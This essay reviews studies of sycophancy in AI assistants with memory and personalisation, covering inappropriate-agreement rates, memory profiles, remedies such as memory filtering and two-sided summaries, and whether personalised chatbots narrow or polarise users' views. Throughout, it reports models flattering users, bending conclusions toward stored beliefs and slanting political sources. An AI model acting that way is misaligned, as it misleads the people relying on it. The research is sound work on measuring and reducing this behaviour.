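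*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. A developer could then see which behaviours a model was exploiting and reward or penalise each one separately. Someone would still have to decide which behaviours indicate that a user has benefited.

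In a study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta on the same 3,298 messages, written to elicit sycophancy, and measured how often each model agreed inappropriately. When the models had no information about the user beyond the message, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The lowest rates show that a commercial model can avoid most inappropriate agreement, at least in a test like this. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, so the figures do not describe the newest systems.

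The average rate was 34.2% when the message suggested that the user did not want disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. In the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people also preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The study doesn't establish that one caused the other, but training on approval would be expected to produce this pattern.

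## How conversation history and memory affect sycophancy

Jain and colleagues used real chat histories to test whether memory makes models more sycophantic, a question that OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o incident had left open. They recruited 38 students at 11 US colleges, with politics ranging from very liberal to very conservative, and asked them to use the study's chatbot for everyday questions for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. Students sent an average of 90 queries each, and the conversations averaged 34,416 tokens. Jain and colleagues then gave these histories to several models and measured agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy separately.

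### Agreement in personal advice

Jain and colleagues measured agreement sycophancy, or flattery of the user's self-image, using ten disputes from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used. The forum had blamed the writer in all ten. They had ChatGPT rewrite each dispute as something a student might ask, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" Five models answered in at most 75 words. GPT-4o counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

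Each model answered without any context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that conversation. The last two columns show the estimated change from the first, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
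| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A memory profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini found no fault with the user from under a third to about three-quarters. For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from.

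Jain and colleagues also tried synthetic conversations of the same length, which covered factual questions and writing tasks and contained nothing about the student. These raised agreement by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, the increases were close to those from the real conversations. Some models evidently become more agreeable after any long chat. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers had to leave those out.

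Unlike the full conversation, the memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction matters more than the profile's contents. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, which fits that explanation. The study did not test the explanation directly by giving the models another student's profile.

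GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Mistakes spread evenly across all kinds of answer would make the differences between contexts look smaller than they are, but if GPT-4o misread personalised answers more often, its mistakes could exaggerate a difference. The test also had no disputes in which the user was right, so a model that always blamed the user would have had a perfect score. The students had talked to only one model for two weeks, whereas commercial assistants build their memories over months, using methods their developers don't fully disclose.

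### Perspective in political explanations

Jain and colleagues measured perspective sycophancy, the framing of information from the user's point of view, on ten political topics, including immigration, abortion and taxes. For each topic, either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 Mini explained one policy that the US government could adopt, once with the student's conversation in the prompt and once without. The student saw both explanations in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their political views.

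Both models also described each student's politics from the conversation, and the students judged the descriptions. The researchers scored these judgements from −2 for very inaccurate to +2 for very accurate, with 0 if the model declined to guess. GPT-4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude's for 45%.

Including the conversation in the prompt made no significant difference by itself. But each additional point of accuracy in the model's picture of the student's politics raised the rating of Claude's explanations by 0.20 and of GPT-4.1 Mini's by 0.12. A very accurate picture therefore added about 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini compared with no picture. The same calculation implies a lower rating when the model guessed wrong, as expected if the model was writing for the views it had inferred.

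Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences probably had nothing to do with the student, since both models answered with some randomness and could have chosen a different policy on a second attempt.

### Fitting an explanation without changing its conclusion

Suppose an assistant has stored notes that Ines likes worked calculations and that she believes long fermentation makes wheat bread safe for people with coeliac disease. She asks whether she can label her 48-hour sourdough gluten-free. She cannot, because EU rules limit gluten-free food to 20 mg of gluten per kilogram.

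The assistant can use the first note and still answer no. It can explain that her 800 g loaf is allowed at most 16 mg of gluten, that the 500 g of flour in it contains about 40,000 mg, and that fermentation would have to destroy more than 99.9% of this. If it uses the second note to tell her that the label is fine, it has changed the conclusion, and a customer could fall ill. If it tells her, truthfully, that fermentation breaks down some gluten but never mentions the label, it leaves her with the same mistaken belief.

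To tell these cases apart, one can ask the question again without the notes. The calculation may disappear, but the "no" should remain.

The political ratings in Jain and colleagues' study can't show whether a model changed the policy it proposed or only how it presented it, because the models were free to choose the policy. A model could raise the ratings by proposing a carbon tax to everybody and presenting it to conservatives as a market solution, or by proposing a carbon tax to one student and more nuclear power to another.

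Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user profile and retrieved memories, and report that adding them worsened sycophancy by 61.7% on average. One of their LLM judges scores how far a personalised answer drifts towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer, so it could count some harmless adaptation as sycophancy.

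### Whose profile and whose conversation

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting only inappropriate agreement. They labelled the claim in each test message by how well the evidence supported it. Their grader's judgements matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 answers.

The messages came from synthetic users, each with a one-paragraph profile and a conversation history of about 32,000 tokens. The researchers placed different combinations of profile and conversation before the same message and compared the answers of 14 models. Without any of this context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points:

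| Conversation before the message | Without a profile | With the user's profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| The user's own conversations | +1.7 | +3.5 |
| Another user's conversations | +2.2 | +5.0 |

The profile had its largest effect when it came directly before the message. It made all 14 models more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile, without any conversation, changed the average by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

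In this comparison, the user's own profile was usually also the more relevant one, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for a particular user and chose the other profile to be as different as possible. The apparent effect of knowing the user may therefore come from the profile's relevance to the message. If a user claims that a herbal tea cured her infection, a profile that describes her faith in herbal medicine bears on the claim, while a profile of an accountant who likes cycling does not. Testing the model with a profile of another person who believed in herbal medicine would show whether it was responding to the individual or to the subject.

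In the study, a stranger's conversations increased inappropriate agreement at least as much as the user's own, so the effect did not depend on information about the user. Even a history in which personal exchanges made up only about 10% of the text raised the rate by 2.4 points. Length alone can't explain this, since the technical questions lowered the rate. But these questions also differed from the personal conversations in subject and tone, so it is unclear which aspect of a social conversation makes models more agreeable.

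This study and Jain and colleagues' both found that a profile usually affected sycophancy more than a full conversation did. The increases in this study were much smaller, perhaps because the profiles came without an instruction to personalise and the measure did not count justified agreement. They may still overestimate the effect in ordinary use, because the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to tempt the models into sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which might have raised or lowered the results.

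The profile's effect did not shrink when agreeing could do more damage. It was 7.0 points when a mistake would have serious consequences and 6.9 when they would be moderate. The human preferences examined in the same paper did not vary consistently with the stakes. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

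In the paper's experiment with grading instructions, the gap between opposing values grew gradually, from 0.3 points after the first 10 training steps to 3.0 points after all 1,000. A profile more than doubled that effect without any training, although the experiments used different models.

### Other ways to overuse a memory

Agreement is only one way in which a memory can spoil an answer. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, also tested for irrelevant personal references and for repetition. They built 1,700 questions around 20 users from a set of long conversations called LoCoMo, then compared six models with and without four memory systems. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini, with the range across the memory systems in the last column. Higher scores are better, up to 100:

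| Type of failure | Example | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, unrelated subject | A keen cook asks about web protocols | 99.9 | 38–78 |
| Irrelevance, misleading link | A basketball player asks about a friend's pulled muscle | 99.6 | 37–59 |
| Sycophancy about facts | An electric-car engineer assumes that electric cars never cause emissions | 81.0 | 38–44 |
| Sycophancy about values | An activist wants agreement that all opponents are immoral | 83.4 | 43–51 |
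| Sycophancy about memories | A user "reminds" the assistant of a stay in Germany that never came up | 68.5 | 22–27 |
| Repetition | A user asks several questions about working from home | 71.9 | 54–63 |

Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1% across all the models. A simple search through past conversations did less harm than systems that summarise or organise what they store. The memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, and the models gave each token of those notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question.

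Hu and colleagues chose the questions in a way that makes the drop look larger than it would be in everyday use. Reviewers compared answers written with and without memory, and kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate. The irrelevance questions are also easy for a model without memory, because it has no personal facts to bring up. The benchmark is better suited to comparing memory systems and remedies than to estimating how often memory causes problems.

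### Filtering memories

Hu and colleagues tested five remedies. Some have the model select the relevant retrieved notes or criticise its first answer, while others condense the notes. The most effective remedies raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered scores on LoCoMo's memory questions by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved recall raised OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%. No remedy brought the OP-Bench score close to its level without memory.

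In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in newer models. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 200 sets of memories and questions designed to cause sycophancy. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 59%. These rates are high partly because they used a search algorithm to find questions that made models fail, and counted a test as failed if any of three attempts failed.

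To reduce sycophancy, Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the system was by then hardly using its memory. Having another language model choose the memories left sycophancy nearly unchanged, which is understandable because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is highly relevant to a question about it. For example, a relevance filter would keep Ines's note about fermentation.

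A filter can instead handle each memory according to the kind of statement it contains. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, had a language model label each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and label the question as objective or personal. Based on these labels, fixed rules kept the memory, dropped it or added a warning, for example that it records "a belief the user holds, not an established fact".

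This reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four small open models that Sharma and colleagues tested. With it, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% accuracy across the benchmark's tasks, compared with 13.5% when they removed every memory. But when a memory conflicted with evidence in the prompt, three of the models still followed the memory at least 80% of the time. The three LLM judges gave conflicting results on whether sorting the memories worked better than adding a warning to all of them.

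### Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in how systems write memories. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked a model a question that the misconception would lead it to answer wrongly. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

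With the full conversation in its prompt, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from a commercial memory system instead, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

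Memory systems often record what the user said and leave out the assistant's objection. When Bensal and colleagues made the assistant criticise the user's misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Mem0 only fell from 43.7% to 42.1%. If the user then accepted the correction, it fell to 6.9%, because the user's own words now contained the right view. Presentation also affected sycophancy, which was 12.6% when the conversation appeared with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the same conversation was presented as a list of memories.

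This explanation fits the larger effect of short profiles in the other studies but can't fully account for it. The students in Jain and colleagues' study had not discussed the disputes with the chatbot beforehand, so their profiles had no relevant objections to leave out.

Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0. They added a warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions, made the system extract notes from the assistant's messages as well, or replaced the notes with summaries that covered both sides of the conversation. The last column shows accuracy on questions about long past conversations:

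| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Unlike the filters, the last two changes reduced sycophancy without harming recall. The summaries were about as compressed as ordinary memories, so their advantage didn't come from having more space.

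Neither change is ready for a product. Bensal and colleagues included the assistant's messages by relabelling them as the user's, so Mem0 often recorded the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. The summaries had no way to replace outdated information, so contradictions would build up over a long history. An assistant that summarised both sides of the conversation would still need something like PAHF's method of rewriting old notes when a user's preferences change.

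## Whether personalised answers create filter bubbles

People who worry about filter bubbles often fail to distinguish three claims: that a person encounters fewer views, that the person's opinions become more extreme, and that the views of different groups diverge.

To test whether personalisation leads someone to see fewer views, researchers would have to compare the sources and arguments in that person's answers with those an unpersonalised assistant would give, and account for what the person reads elsewhere. To test whether opinions become more extreme, they would have to question the same people before and after they use a personalised assistant, alongside a comparison group. The claim that groups grow further apart concerns the gap between their average opinions, or between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other.

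A person can read only one side of an issue without changing their opinion. Everyone in two groups can also become more extreme without the groups moving apart. Suppose two Democrats are at 2 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two Republicans are at 3 and 6. If all four move one point away from the midpoint, the Democrats end up at 1 and 6 and the Republicans at 2 and 7, but the parties' averages are still one point apart.

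The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 when he warned about search engines and news feeds. Later evidence often showed weaker effects than he feared. Hagar (2026) reports in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* that audits of ordinary search engines found fairly little personalisation. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) note in *Generative Echo Chamber?* that other researchers found people avoid opposing views less than theory predicted, and that some seek them out.

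### Searching by conversation

Sharma and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot makes people's searches more one-sided. They gave each of 115 people in the United States a disputed question about universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Participants stated their opinion, made at least three searches, wrote a short essay and then stated their opinion again. Forty used a conventional search page, 38 used a chatbot based on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

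The main measure was the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing opinion minus the share that went against it. This was 1.5% with web search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. The effect sizes relative to web search (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.76 and 0.60, which are medium to large. Because participants made only three or four queries each, the difference is about one extra one-sided query for every two people.

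This doesn't establish that chatbot users encountered fewer views. Search users also chose which results to open, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that opposed them. Chatbot users didn't make that choice, because the chatbot summarised articles from both sides for them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable measure of what people took in.

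Participants' stated opinions hardly changed in any group, and the groups' essays were equally one-sided. But when participants then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 0.8 for web search users. Sharma and colleagues count this as polarisation, although participants rated the articles only once, so the ratings can't show a change in any individual.

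For a second experiment, they recruited 148 more people and deliberately biased the chatbot. One version took the participant's side and another took the opposite side, and each drew only on neutral documents and documents that supported its position. The 75 chatbot users from the first experiment served as the neutral group:

| Measure | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot | Effect size, agreeing compared with neutral |
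|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% | 1.01 |
| Shift towards original side (six-point scale) | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.39 |
| One-sidedness of essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% | 0.37 |
| Gap in agreement with the two articles | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 | 0.42 |
| Gap in trust in the two articles | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

(The paper prints an effect size of 0.7 for the essays, but its averages and standard deviations imply 0.37.)

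The agreeing and neutral chatbots produced statistically significant differences only in queries and agreement. The average shift in opinion was about a quarter of a point. The opposing chatbot may have made essays more balanced, but it had little effect on queries or opinions. Participants noticed when the chatbot opposed them, but did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

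The chatbot ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, far behind current models. The researchers also created the bias themselves, by asking each participant's opinion and configuring the chatbot to match it. An assistant that learns from a user would first have to infer the user's opinion, and even then might not let it affect the answer.

### What assistants do with a user's politics

Hagar examined how a stored opinion affects the answers of six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with either no memory or a short note about the user. For each question, a model always received the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article with a false claim or conspiracy theory.

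When the memory named a publisher the user liked, the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican moved the first three sources politically to the right by about as much as replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and could have been chance. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

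A shift towards the user's side doesn't always narrow the selection. Without memory, all six models favoured left-leaning sources. The Republican note moved GPT-6.1 Sol closer to an even balance, from −0.36 to about −0.12 on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of sources from left and right.

Another note recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. An answer can cite an article to criticise it, so these figures don't show how often the model endorsed the claim.

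Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, measured the positions that six systems took in 7,500 scripted conversations. In each one, the user revealed an opinion in small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's view, Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservative users' views, and Gemma 4 declined to take a side. Claude Opus 4.8 stated a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost no one else, but did not adapt it to their views. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user.

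Testing a system without regard to who is asking would miss much of this personalisation. If the system expressed a position of 1 out of 10 on abortion to half its users and 9 to the other half, its average of 5 would look neutral.

The 38 students in Jain and colleagues' study also found the model's explanations closer to their own politics when the model had inferred those politics correctly. But a position that a model gives when a user presses for one is different from the range of arguments in an ordinary answer. Hagar and Timoneda used no real users, so they could not count the views that people encounter over time. Simulated users are a poor substitute, since those in PRISM-X raised a narrower range of subjects than the people they were modelled on.

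### Opinions after a conversation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots had this effect because they chose facts that favoured one side. Their validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also regarded these chatbots as unbiased.

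Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no such effect in that study. Their own experiment covered 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of them, said which way they were leaning, and then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot.

The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they used the chatbot than when they had none. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a flattering answer contains facts and objections that the person had overlooked. Most of the decisions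 were not political, and people may hold political opinions more firmly than investment plans.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research political issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Political beliefs changed by almost the same amount in both groups. In a separate study with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs made no difference either.

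These results are weaker evidence about extreme opinions than they appear. Luettgau and colleagues measure a change in extremism as a move from one side of an issue to the other, so they would miss somebody who went from mild to complete agreement. Shifts in opposite directions could also cancel out in their averages.

Some chatbots lead people towards views they don't already hold. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* tested the most widely used chatbots and found that conversations steered hardliners on both sides towards more moderate positions, even when the chatbot knew their politics. Unlike the opposing chatbot in the 2024 experiment, the one in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) changed participants' opinions more than a chatbot that agreed with them, but participants trusted the opposing chatbot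 less.

### Gaps between groups

*DeliberationBench* (2026) tests more directly whether groups drift apart. 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with language models, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans across 65 questions changed by +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed policies with one another, the gap had shrunk by 0.31.

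Feelings between groups need to be measured separately. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who practised political arguments with and without an AI partner. Overall, the partner made no significant difference to how much more favourably people viewed their own party's supporters than the other party's.

The conversations in these experiments were short, and the chatbots had not learned about the participants over months of use. A small influence could accumulate over a year or fade by the next day. A company could test this by switching memory on for a random half of its volunteers and, several months later, comparing the two groups' opinions and the sources they had seen.

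### Which parts of an answer may vary

Companies have to decide what to personalise before they have such evidence. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes limits at three levels. The law sets the outermost limits, such as a ban on threats of violence, and the model's provider has to enforce them. Model and application providers can then add their own restrictions and requirements. Users choose freely within the limits set by the first two levels.

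Kirk and colleagues would let a user have a sarcastic assistant, because tone carries little risk, but not a racist one. They would also let models express different political views to different users, within liberal democratic values. But a provider could require its model to present several viewpoints on a contentious question, such as whether cannabis should be legal. Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles should decide what belongs at each level, such as the provider's or the user's.

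Suppose Ines asks for a summary of a proposal to raise the minimum wage by €1 an hour, and her assistant knows that she owns a bakery and dislikes wage regulation. The summary can be short and informal, and it can show that 400 hours of minimum-wage work a month would cost her another €400 in wages. It should still include the case for the increase, even if she would rather not read it.

The distinction is less clear when useful details make a summary one-sided. If Ines's assistant calculates her extra costs and her employee's assistant calculates his extra pay, both summaries are accurate, but each emphasises one side. A preference for short answers can have a similar effect, because a two-sentence summary may have room for only one of these consequences.

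One workable rule would let tone, length and examples vary but require both summaries to contain the same main arguments and identify the same facts as disputed. A developer could check this by comparing the summaries different users receive. Gârbacea also recommends explicit requirements for diversity, but warns that pooled training has the opposite danger, because if a shared model leans to one side, everyone who uses it gets the same slant.

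The argument from autonomy is that adults are entitled to choose what they read. Nobody makes newspaper readers buy a second paper with the opposite politics. Kirk and colleagues count control over a model's values as a benefit of personalisation, because it frees users from constraints that technology companies impose. Requiring balance gives some of that control back to the companies, which must decide what is disputed and which arguments to include. Timoneda found that the companies' systems already handle abortion in very different ways.

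This argument is strong if Ines asks for only the case against the increase, perhaps to prepare for a debate, but much weaker if the assistant has inferred her politics and slanted the summary without telling her. The participants who could not tell an agreeing chatbot from a neutral one had not chosen to hear one side. Columbia Journalism Review describes research suggesting that users have far less choice over what an assistant stores about them than companies imply.

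A balanced default that users can override with an explicit request would protect Ines in both cases. A limit she could not override would need a stronger justification, such as harm to other people. Driving groups apart could be such a harm, but the experiments so far have not shown that personalised answers do this.
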